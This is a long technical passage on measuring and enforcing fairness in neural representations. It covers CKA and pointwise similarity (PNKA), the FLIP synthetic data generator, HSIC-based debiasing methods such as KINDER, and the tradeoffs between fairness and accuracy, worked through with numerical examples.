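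A loss function turns a network's mistakes into a penalty that training is meant to reduce. To find out which one works best on such data, the researchers trained the network three times with each of six loss functions, then drew CKA maps of the networks' layers.

On faces, three of the loss functions gave similar maps. On colored digits, all six produced a small block of nearly identical layers near the output. The sum-of-squares loss tended to produce large blocks on almost every dataset. The researchers concluded that a network trained on biased data generalizes well only if its layers become gradually less similar with depth, and recommended two common losses, softmax cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood.

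Their accuracy results only partly support this. On the corrupted photographs, the sum of squares reached 34.8 percent, the second-highest accuracy of the six, despite the blocks in its map. The squared-distance loss reached only 25.3 percent, although the researchers judged its map to be among the best on that dataset. They compared the maps by eye and did not measure how gradual each one was. On faces, accuracy ranged from 49.7 to 57.0 percent, where guessing between two classes would give about 50. The face maps therefore mostly describe networks that had barely learned to recognize age in the test images.

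The maps also can't isolate a demographic group. Each one pools women's and men's faces and compares a network only with itself. A block of similar layers could come from the loss function, the network's depth or a few dominant images, none of which has to involve gender. The researchers wanted to know how images that follow the pattern and images that break it affect the representation, but their maps don't separate the two.

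To isolate gender, a study could train one network on the biased faces and another on faces with equal numbers of women and men at each age. It could then compute conditioned CKA between the two networks separately for young women, old women, young men and old men, using the same number of test images for each group. If the biased network had learned gender as a shortcut for age, the two networks' representations might differ most for old women and young men, who don't fit the pattern in the biased training data. The accuracy for each group would show whether those differences came with more mistakes.

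## Measuring what debiasing does to each individual

Even a CKA score computed only for old women is an average over every old woman in the test set. Debiasing, meaning any change to a model intended to reduce bias, could move all of their representations slightly or a few of them a long way, and the score could be the same in both cases.

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity*, object that current evaluations of debiasing mostly give one overall estimate of unfairness and look only at a model's output on one task. Their alternative, Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment (PNKA), gives each person a separate score for how much debiasing changed their representation. They introduced PNKA in *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), with experiments on images and words.

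### What group totals leave out

Suppose a hospital's model flags 30 of 100 women as high-risk. After debiasing, it still flags 30, but 10 of them are women it didn't flag before, and 10 women it used to flag are no longer flagged. The rate of positive predictions is the same, but 20 women get a different decision. Goethals and colleagues found that bias mitigation often reorders people within a group as well as between groups. They argue that such changes are hard to explain and that the usual comparison of accuracy and fairness misses them.

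The earlier *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) traces these effects back to the training data. It estimates how much one training example affects the model's treatment of another person when training includes a group fairness constraint. The estimate multiplies how strongly training on that example changes the model's output for that person by the slope of the constraint. This requires access to the training process, whereas PNKA needs only the two finished tables of activations.

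### The formula

Let K be the Gram matrix of the original model and L that of the debiased model, both built from centered tables. Row i of K lists person i's similarity to everyone in the dataset, including themselves. PNKA is the cosine of the angle between that row and the same row of L:

PNKA(i) = (Kᵢ · Lᵢ) / (‖Kᵢ‖ × ‖Lᵢ‖)

The people in the row are the reference set. A score of 1 means that person i's similarities to them have kept the same proportions, and a negative score means that people who used to resemble person i now tend to be opposites of person i.

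Suppose a model places 100 patients on a single axis, 50 at +1 and 50 at −1, and debiasing moves patient 1 from +1 to −1. The average falls from 0 to −0.02, so centering shifts every patient by +0.02.

| | Patient 1 | The 49 others at +1 | The 50 at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Position after, centered | −0.98 | 1.02 | −0.98 |
| Similarity to patient 1 before | 1 | 1 | −1 |
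| Similarity to patient 1 after | 0.96 | −1.00 | 0.96 |
| Pointwise score | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The average pointwise score and CKA are both 0.96. From either number alone, a reader might conclude that debiasing changed almost nothing, although patient 1 is now on the opposite side of the axis.

### How it relates to CKA

CKA is the cosine between the two whole matrices, so it is also a weighted sum of the pointwise scores:

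CKA = Σ wᵢ × PNKA(i), where wᵢ = ‖Kᵢ‖‖Lᵢ‖ / (‖K‖‖L‖)

People far from the average have longer rows and therefore more weight in CKA. If one patient's row is twice as long as another's in both models, the first patient counts four times as much. A plain average of the pointwise scores counts both patients equally. Kolling and colleagues report that this average gives results similar to CKA's in practice.

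Like CKA, PNKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections and overall scale, and it can compare layers of different widths. Comparing a person's two lists of activations directly would fail when units are misaligned or the widths differ.

But normalizing each row separately discards the rows' relative lengths, which affect CKA. In the earlier example of the diamond and the square, patient 1's row is (4, −4, 0, 0) in one model and (2, −2, 0, 0) in the other, and patient 3's rows are (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 2, −2). All four patients have a pointwise score of 1, while CKA is 0.857. The weights add up to less than 1 here because the rows' lengths changed in different proportions.

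PNKA can therefore miss a change that matters to one person. In the example with 100 patients, if the axis represented severity of illness and debiasing had moved patient 1 from +1 to +2, the model would place her twice as far above average as before. But her score would be 0.995, the same as everyone else's.

### Two ordinary training runs

Before studying debiasing, Kolling and colleagues measured how much individual scores vary when two networks differ only in their random starting weights. They trained pairs of 18-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their last hidden layers on 10,000 test images. Earlier studies had found a CKA above 0.9 for such pairs. Most images had high pointwise scores, but on average 710 of the 10,000 scored below 0.85.

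The two networks made different predictions for most of the low-scoring images, and most of these images were also misclassified. High-scoring images had more of the same nearest neighbors in both networks. When the researchers altered 10 percent of the test images so that they no longer resembled the training data, those images got lower scores than the rest.

These results set a baseline for debiasing studies. If retraining alone gives 7 percent of examples a low score, low scores for a few percent of people after debiasing aren't evidence that debiasing had an effect. An analyst can retrain the original model without debiasing, compute everyone's score between the two ordinary runs, and subtract that variation from the change measured after debiasing. Each group needs its own baseline, because a group with more unusual records or borderline cases would probably have more low scores in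 any pair of models.

The researchers also used PNKA to study what single units do. They removed one unit at a time from the last hidden layer and found the 100 images whose representations changed most. For each class, they chose the 50 units, about a tenth of the layer, whose 100 images included the most from that class. A probe trained on the 50 units for cats classified 98.3 percent of cats correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for 50 random units and none for the 50 units least associated with cats. The 98.3 percent may overstate the units' usefulness, because a probe that labels too many images "cat" would also get most cats right. An analyst could look for units tied to a demographic group in the same way, by removing each unit and checking whose representations change most.

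### Group fairness and individual fairness

Some fairness methods for tabular data aim for group fairness, and others aim for individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that practitioners use individual fairness less because they first have to define who counts as similar, and that improving one kind of fairness often worsens the other.

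Kolling and colleagues found that group fairness constraints mainly changed the representations of a small subset of people and left the majority's highly similar to the originals, while individual fairness constraints changed nearly everyone's to a similar degree.

The definitions alone make this difference plausible. Suppose a lender approves 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. Approving 50 more women would achieve demographic parity without changing the other 950 decisions. Individual fairness applies to every pair of people, and 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. Changing how the model treats one applicant changes how her treatment compares with that of the 999 others, so correcting it for one person tends to require correcting it for others.

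In the lending example, debiasing would most likely affect the women just below the approval threshold, since approving them requires the smallest change. But the lender could also reach parity by rejecting 50 of the men it had approved, which would affect men just above the threshold. A method that alters a representation rather than individual decisions may affect people far from any threshold. To find out who they are, an auditor can sort people by pointwise score and check the group, true outcome and original prediction of those with the lowest scores. If nearly all of them belong to one group, the harm or benefit of debiasing falls on that group, even though the average score for the whole population is high.

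The researchers also report that PNKA scores reliably predict how models trained on the representations will behave. This matches the image experiment, where low scores were associated with disagreement between predictions. These findings support using the scores to screen representations before training a model for a particular task.

### Did debiasing change the right words?

Word embeddings give each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in text. They can absorb stereotypes, such as an association between "nurse" and women. Kolling and colleagues used the SemBias test to compare a standard set of embeddings, GloVe, with three debiased versions. Each SemBias item has four word pairs. One pair differs in gender by definition ("waiter" and "waitress"), one reflects a gender stereotype ("doctor" and "nurse"), and two have no relation to gender ("dog" and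 "cat"). Good debiasing should weaken the stereotypical associations while preserving the gender differences that are part of a word's definition.

| Version | Method | Gain on SemBias | Change measured by PNKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-GloVe | Keeps harmless gender information and removes stereotypes | Marginal | Very small for almost all words |
| GN-GloVe | Confines gender information to particular dimensions | Substantial | Considerable for a subset of words |
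| GP-GN-GloVe | Applies the first method to GN-GloVe | Substantial | Considerable for a subset of words |

In all three versions, words that define gender, such as "waitress", changed the most. The researchers had expected stereotyped words to change most. To find out how the words had changed, they projected each one onto the direction from "she" to "he". GN-GloVe and GP-GN-GloVe had mainly strengthened the gender component of words like "waitress" and had done much less to reduce it in stereotyped words.

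A SemBias score can improve this way because the test compares pairs with one another. Suppose the gender difference is 0.6 for "waiter" and "waitress" and 0.4 for "doctor" and "nurse". The gap between the pairs doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 if the second figure falls to 0.2 or if the first rises to 0.8, but raising the first leaves the stereotype as strong as before.

The projection is better evidence for this conclusion than the pointwise scores. Gender is only one of many directions in which words differ, so removing it from a word may barely affect the word's similarities to the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose words vary equally in all directions, and 5 percent of a word's squared length lies along the gender direction. Removing that component from this word alone would give it a score of about 0.975, and doubling the component would give it about 0.979. "Nurse" could therefore have a high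 score even if debiasing succeeded, and the score doesn't show whether the stereotype was removed or strengthened.

GN-GloVe's design also makes part of the result less surprising. GN-GloVe gathers gender information into a few dimensions, so it has to rearrange the words that carry the most of it, which are the words that define gender. This doesn't excuse the remaining stereotypes. Earlier research had shown that stereotyped occupations such as "nurse" and "teacher" can still cluster together after debiasing removes the main gender direction, and that a classifier can recover the original bias from the debiased embeddings. Kolling and colleagues later extended their analysis to sentences and again found that existing methods failed to remove biases from stereotypical examples.

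### A low score is not a verdict

Like CKA, PNKA can't show which of two models is better, so a low score doesn't show whether debiasing helped or harmed a patient. To find out, the analyst needs the patient's true outcome and both models' predictions for that patient.

One person's outcome may not show whether debiasing made their prediction better or worse. If a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 20 to 40 percent and the patient survives, the new prediction isn't necessarily worse, because many patients with a true risk of 40 percent survive. Among several hundred people with low scores, the analyst can check whether the debiased model's predicted risks match the observed death rate more closely than the original model's did. A handful of people in a small group may be too few for a reliable answer.

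A person's score can also fall because other people's activations changed. If debiasing leaves a woman's activations unchanged but shifts those of half the men, her similarities to those men change and her score drops. The drop is informative if the next step ranks patients against one another, but if that step applies a fixed formula to each patient's activations, her prediction stays the same.

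### Choosing the reference set

A pointwise score therefore always depends on who is in the reference set. To get one number per group, an analyst could average the scores of the group's members, computed with everyone as the reference set. This average can differ completely from conditioned CKA, which uses only the group as the reference set.

The eight patients from the earlier centering examples show how much the two can differ. As before, g is +1 for women and −1 for men, and u and v are unrelated patterns within each group.

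| Columns in the two models | Conditioned CKA for women | Women's average pointwise score |
|---|---|---|
| (5g, u) and (5g, v) | 0 | 0.998 |
| (u) and (u, 5g) | 1 | 0.04 |
| (u) and (u for women, −u for men) | 1 | 0 |

In the first pair, the models represent women differently, but the pointwise average doesn't show this because the distance between women and men is so large. In the other two pairs, the pointwise average is low because women's relation to men has changed, which conditioned CKA doesn't measure. If the analyst uses only women as the reference set and centers on their average, the pointwise averages become 0, 1 and 1, the same as the conditioned CKA values. With real data the two measures would still differ somewhat, because CKA gives more weight to women far from the average.

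A common reference set helps when groups differ in size. With 96 units, the chance level of conditioned CKA is about 0.66 for a group of 50 and 0.09 for a group of 1,000. The chance level of a pointwise score depends in the same way on the size of the reference set, so it is about 0.08 for both groups if all 1,050 people serve as the reference set. Excluding each person's similarity to themselves from the row removes most of this remaining chance level.

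However, the larger group dominates the comparison. In the same example, only 50 of the 1,050 entries in a minority patient's row involve her own group. If all entries are about equally large, her score is still about 0.95 when those 50 become unrelated to their original values and the rest stay the same. Drawing a reference set with equal numbers from each group reduces this problem.

The analyst can also split each row into two scores, one against the person's own group and one against everyone else. For the third pair of models in the table, every woman scores 1 against the other women and −1 against the men. The combined score of 0 shows only that something changed, while the split scores show that the change is in the women's similarities to the men.

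## Training models to make groups' representations alike

Yfantidou and colleagues measured similarity in models that were already trained, so the link they reported between similarity and accuracy could have other causes. A more direct test is to train a model to represent two groups alike and then check whether its results become fairer. Hyrup and colleagues did this in August 2025 with FLIP, a generator of synthetic tabular data.

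A hospital or statistics office might publish made-up records in place of real ones to protect people's privacy, but it usually can't know how they will be used. A bank's dataset for predicting loan decisions, for example, can also be used to predict income. FLIP is therefore designed to make all the other columns independent of the protected attribute, rather than to make one particular prediction fair. Nothing else in a record should then reveal the person's sex.

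### Comparing units instead of people

To compare women with men inside one model without matching rows, FLIP uses transposed CKA, which swaps the rows and columns of both tables. Let A hold the women's activations and B the men's, with one row per person and one column per unit:

transposed CKA(A, B) = CKA(Aᵀ, Bᵀ) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ × ‖BBᵀ‖)

Each row of Aᵀ and Bᵀ represents a unit. Both tables come from the same network, so corresponding rows represent the same unit. The women and men therefore don't need to be paired, and the two groups can differ in size.

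Transposed CKA equals the cosine between the matrices AᵀA and BᵀB. For each pair of units, AᵀA contains the sum, over all the women, of the product of the two units' activations. BᵀB contains the same sums for the men. Transposed CKA is therefore high if the same units tend to be active together in both groups.

Small batches lower the transposed CKA score, which can make identical groups look different. If women and men have the same distribution, with p independent units of equal variance and n people in each group, the earlier calculation for unrelated layers applies with rows and columns swapped, and the expected score is about n/(n + p). With 96 units, two identical groups would score about 0.34 with 50 people each and 0.91 with 1,000 each. Ordinary CKA has the opposite bias, making unrelated models look similar in small samples.

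### Groups that match but are easy to tell apart

Hyrup and colleagues correctly observe that if a representation is independent of sex, it has the same distribution for women and men. The two groups' activation patterns must then match, and transposed CKA is 1 in a large sample. But FLIP relies on the converse, that matching patterns imply independence, which is false.

A derivation shows why. Suppose the women's activations center on a point m and the men's on −m, and both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ around their centers. The average product of each pair of units is then given by

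women: Σ + mmᵀ

men: Σ + (−m)(−m)ᵀ = Σ + mmᵀ

The two tables are identical, so transposed CKA is 1. If m is large compared with the spread, a straight line between the centers still separates the sexes almost perfectly. For example, two women could be at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and two men at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). In both groups, the squares of the first unit's activations sum to 18, the squares of the second's sum to 2, and the products of the two sum to 0, but the sign of the first unit's activation identifies every person's sex.

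Centering doesn't solve the problem. The paper assumes centered tables but doesn't specify which average to subtract. Subtracting each person's average across units changes both groups' tables in the same way, and subtracting each group's own average removes m. Subtracting the average of everyone makes the problem worse because, with equal numbers of women and men, it always puts the two group averages at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. The score would then miss any difference in averages between groups with the same spread.

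Transposed CKA also ignores overall scale. If both groups center on zero but the men's activations are twice as spread out, the score is again 1, and a classifier could partly separate the sexes by distance from the center. A score of 1 therefore doesn't establish that the representations are independent of sex, although a score clearly below 1 in a large sample does rule out independence.

### Two training phases

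FLIP first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers (its latent representation) and then rebuilds the record from that list. Phase 1 trains the network to rebuild records accurately. Each batch contains equal numbers of women and men, and an extra loss pushes the average predicted probability of each sex toward 50 percent.

Phase 2 changes the goal. Its loss has two parts:

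loss = distance from the phase 1 representation − λ × transposed CKA between the sexes

The fairness weight λ sets how strongly training favors similarity. The distance term penalizes the network for moving far from what it learned in phase 1. Without this penalty, the network could reach a perfect score by discarding information. For instance, if all activations varied along a single direction through zero, the two groups' tables would be proportional and transposed CKA would be 1.

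FLIP applies this loss to the latent representation, the decoder's output and the final columns. For the first two, it measures distance with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two clouds of points by projecting them onto many lines. For the final columns, it uses the phase 1 loss in place of the distance. It also computes transposed CKA separately for each column there and averages the results, so that columns with many categories don't dominate.

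After both phases, Hyrup and colleagues train a diffusion model to turn random noise into new latent representations, which the decoder converts into synthetic records.

FLIP can also train under differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. It caps each record's effect on a training step and adds noise. The parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values mean stricter privacy. Balanced batches draw members of the smaller group more often, which exposes their records more, so FLIP sets a separate noise level for each group.

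### Why predicting the group is a separate test

Transposed CKA can be high even when groups differ obviously, so the researchers needed a test that doesn't use CKA. They trained a classifier to predict sex from all the other columns and recorded its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates on women and on men. An error of 0 means that the classifier predicts everyone's sex correctly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example with centers at m and −m, transposed CKA is 1 and the balanced error is close to 0.

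The balanced error also limits how unfair later decisions can be. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves that the lowest balanced error any classifier can reach sets an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of every decision based on the same representation. The reason is that anyone can use the decision itself to guess the group. If a lender approves 70 percent of men and 40 percent of women, guessing "man" for every approved applicant is wrong for 30 percent of men and 40 percent of women, a balanced error of 0.35. In general:

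gap = 1 − 2 × balanced error of this guess ≤ 1 − 2 × lowest possible balanced error

If a classifier predicts group membership poorly from the representations, that is evidence of fairness but not a guarantee, because a better classifier might predict it more accurately.

A generator can also pass the test unhelpfully, by filling in the sex column at random. No classifier can then predict that column, but occupations and family roles are still as strongly tied to each other as in the real data. The researchers therefore added a second test, adversarial cluster balance. A classifier infers each person's sex from the other columns, and a clustering method sorts the records into two clusters without using sex. If one cluster contains 60 percent of the inferred women and 30 percent of the inferred men, its balance is 30/60, or 0.5. The score is the lower of the two clusters' balances, and 1 is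 best.

### Results on four datasets

Hyrup and colleagues tested FLIP on the US Adult census data, a Dutch census, and newer US census data from Alabama and Utah. The four datasets have between 16,221 and 43,914 records each, and the protected attribute in all of them is sex. They used three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the records and tests on the rest, repeating until each third has served as the test set once. They measured usefulness by the AUC on each dataset's usual prediction task.

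The table gives each generator's average change relative to the real data. FLIP's fairness weight is 4.

| Generator | Balanced error in predicting sex | Adversarial cluster balance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, no privacy noise | +66.76% | +26.98% | −10.46% |
| FLIP, ε = 3 | +67.84% | +20.87% | −10.42% |
| PreFair, almost no noise | +25.59% | +19.20% | −13.40% |
| PreFair, ε = 3 | +25.51% | +4.84% | −15.58% |
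| TabularARGN, no noise | +14.33% | +7.24% | −6.24% |
| TabularARGN, ε = 3 | +13.18% | +10.65% | −6.07% |
| TabFairGAN | +7.07% | −8.85% | −5.36% |
| FLDGM | +49.12% | −65.59% | −31.24% |

FLIP improved most on both fairness measures, but TabularARGN and TabFairGAN lost less AUC. The researchers could not reproduce FLDGM's published results, so its row is weak evidence about that method.

Relative changes can make the remaining problem look smaller than it is. A rise of 66.76 percent would take a balanced error of 0.30 to 0.50, the best possible value, but would take an error of 0.20 only to 0.33. In the second case, a decision based on the records could still have a demographic parity gap of 33 percentage points.

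Privacy noise reduced the gain in cluster balance but hardly affected the balanced error. On Adult, both measures were slightly worse when strict privacy was combined with a low fairness weight. The researchers suggest that noise hides the subtle patterns that training needs to adjust, so a private model may need a higher fairness weight, which would reduce quality further.

They also used the Adult data to predict each of the other columns in turn. FLIP was fairer than the other generators for most columns, most notably marital status, family relationship, age and weekly working hours. For income, the usual target, it was competitive only at higher fairness weights. The other generators improved fairness mainly for income.

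### How much of this comes from CKA?

No ablation compares results with and without the transposed CKA term. Both phases use balanced batches and the 50 percent loss, either of which could account for part of the gains.

The 50 percent loss is a particular concern because it could raise the balanced error even without CKA. As Hyrup and colleagues write the phase 1 loss, it rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding every column except sex. The probabilities for sex only have to average out evenly, so the autoencoder could assign sex almost at random. The gain in cluster balance is therefore better evidence that the other columns changed, but it is much smaller than the gain in balanced error.

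The best evidence for the CKA term is a series of runs on the Adult dataset with different values of λ, which multiplies only that term. Fairness improved as λ rose and leveled off at 4, while higher values noticeably reduced quality. In tests that predicted each column in turn, fairness also tended to improve with λ, though not in every case. So the term probably has an effect, but the results don't show how large it is or whether a simpler penalty, such as the distance between the groups' averages, would work as well.

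The paper acknowledges that FLIP can produce impossible records, such as "male wives". In the Adult data, a person's family role can reveal their sex, so removing every link between the two columns means labeling some men as wives. The researchers suggest removing such columns beforehand. They also note that no one can properly measure the quality of the synthetic data, because the right comparison would be an unbiased version of the population, which nobody has.

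### Penalizing dependence on the group label

In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort fairness penalties into three families: those that match prediction statistics across groups, those that align representations, and those that directly reduce dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. FLIP belongs to the second family. A dependence penalty can also act on representations, by lowering their HSIC with the group label.

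The two approaches respond to different kinds of differences between groups. Each row below shows a simple case in which the samples are large and the groups differ in only one way.

| Difference between the groups | Transposed CKA | Linear HSIC with the label | Gaussian HSIC with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages at m and −m | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| One group twice as spread out around zero | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
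| Spread in different directions around zero | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |

The Gaussian kernel detects all three because its population HSIC is zero only under independence, but in practice the bandwidth still matters. In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) trained representations so that a statistical test could not tell groups apart. They warn that a network can retain group information at a scale where a single Gaussian kernel barely detects it, so they used a grid of bandwidths.

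Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use HSIC as a penalty on language models' representations. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to lower the representation's HSIC with the protected attribute while keeping its HSIC with the task label and the original representation high. It then reshapes the result to make task-relevant information easier to preserve, and repeats both steps. This gradual approach helps because HSIC adds many kinds of dependence into one number, and a single round of training could lose the weaker ones that the task needs.

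They also explain why some earlier kernel methods leaked information. Those methods mapped representations into a kernel's feature space and removed only what a linear classifier could find there, so a nonlinear classifier working in the same space could still recover the attribute.

### Removing group directions with KINDER

KINDER, which Mogharabin and colleagues published in November 2026, has the same goal but uses a layer inside the model instead of a penalty, so the model's usual loss stays the same. They use HSIC only to measure the result.

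The layer first converts each representation into several hundred cosines of random weighted sums, which together approximate a Gaussian kernel. The first-order version keeps a running average of these features for each group, finds the directions in which the averages differ, and removes them. The second-order version also removes directions in which the groups' covariances differ, and higher-order versions target finer differences in the shape of the groups' distributions. KINDER needs group labels only while it learns the directions.

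The researchers used Moji, a collection of tweets that a model classifies as positive or negative, to test how much each order removes. The groups are African-American English and Standard American English.

| Version | HSIC with dialect, relative to before | Gap between group averages, relative to before | Change to the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.155 |
| Second order | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.362 |
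| Third order | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.540 |

Even the third order leaves 43 percent of the measured dependence. The first row is puzzling because the measured gap barely moved. Two groups' averages differ along a single direction, so removing it should bring the gap close to zero, as the paper's theory predicts for the whole population. Running averages that lag behind the data could be one reason, but the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

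The next table gives a rough check of whether less dependence means fairer predictions. It lists HSIC on Moji alongside the gap in true positive rate between dialects, using the larger of the gaps for the two sentiment classes. The original model's gap was 25.6 points.

| Method | How it chooses what to remove | HSIC with dialect | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KINDER | Differences between group averages and shapes | 0.46 | 16.7 |
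| INLP | Directions that repeated linear classifiers use | 0.56 | 25.3 |
| SUP | Directions sufficient to predict the group | 0.89 | 23.8 |
| RLACE | Directions that a linear adversary uses | 1.01 | 23.9 |
| KCE | The same, in a kernel's feature space | 1.10 | 23.6 |

KINDER has the lowest dependence and by far the smallest gap. Among the other four methods, INLP removed the most dependence but has the largest gap. A single dependence score therefore predicts this kind of fairness poorly, although five methods on one dataset are too few for a firm conclusion.

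KINDER's gain on Moji came with a small drop in accuracy, from 80.1 to 79.2 percent. On Bias in Bios, a dataset of 396,189 short biographies labeled with 28 professions, accuracy rose from 80.9 to 81.9 percent, and the largest gender gap in true positive rate fell from 47.3 to 41.5 points.

Results on MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of hospital records than the one Yfantidou and colleagues used, were less stable. In the main experiment on predicting deaths, KINDER reduced a combined measure of racial disparity from 23.2 to 15.4 points. When Mogharabin and colleagues averaged three training runs, the disparity was 20.6 points without KINDER and 22.1 with it, with a standard deviation of 8.3. The measure compares the racial groups with the best and worst results, and the smallest group makes up only 0.2 percent of the data, so a few patients can change it a lot. Gender disparity fell in both the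 main experiment and the three-run average. Age disparity rose from 2.5 to 3.3 points in the main experiment but fell from 3.25 to 2.23 in the average.

### When independence costs accuracy

As the earlier calculation for older and younger patients showed, full independence from the group conflicts with accuracy when the true outcome is more common in one group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general limit for any model that satisfies demographic parity:

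error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference between the groups' true outcome rates

Suppose 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women have a high income, and a model predicts a high income for the same share of each group. If that share is 20 percent, the model must be wrong about at least 10 percent of each group. If it is 10 percent, the model can be right about every woman but must be wrong about at least 20 percent of men. Whatever the share, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10 percent or more. This limit applies to every training method, but it disappears when the groups have equal outcome rates.

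Moji is an extreme case. According to the dataset summary by Mogharabin and colleagues, the correct label is "positive" for 90 percent of tweets in one dialect group and 10 percent in the other. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 80 percentage points. The groups are equally large, so accuracy could not exceed 60 percent. If the test tweets have the same imbalance, KINDER could reach its 79.2 percent accuracy only because its predictions still depended on dialect.

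The same conflict may explain part of FLIP's loss in AUC. If FLIP fully succeeded, women and men would have high incomes equally often in its synthetic data, but the researchers tested models on real records, where the rates may differ. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose, since a model that accurately reproduces the income gap may be undesirable if the gap partly reflects discrimination. Hyrup and colleagues concede that full independence may not be the best goal when the task is known.

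### Making groups alike within each outcome

An alternative is to require similarity only among people with the same true outcome, which corresponds to equalized odds. One version of KINDER takes this approach, keeping separate averages for each combination of group and label. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) distinguishes demographic parity from accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. Accuracy parity and equalized odds both allow a perfect model even when outcome rates differ between groups.

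Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, turned the idea into a single penalty. For each group, they mix the representations of people with positive and negative outcomes in the first group's proportions, then measure the kernel distance between the two groups' mixtures. Training would minimize the prediction error plus λ times the squared distance. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments. Ni and Huo prove that some predictor must violate demographic parity if the groups' outcome rates differ, the distance is near zero, and the representation is still useful for predicting outcomes in the second group.

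Mixing the outcomes before comparing the groups can make the penalty zero even when the groups' representations differ for each outcome. Suppose half of each group has a positive outcome, and a representation places women with positive outcomes at +1 and women with negative outcomes at −1, but does the reverse for men. Half of each group is then at +1 and half at −1, so the penalty is zero. A model that predicts positive outcomes at +1 and negative outcomes at −1 would be right about every woman and wrong about every man, the worst possible violation of equalized odds. Deka and Sutherland avoid this by comparing the groups separately for each outcome and adding up the results.
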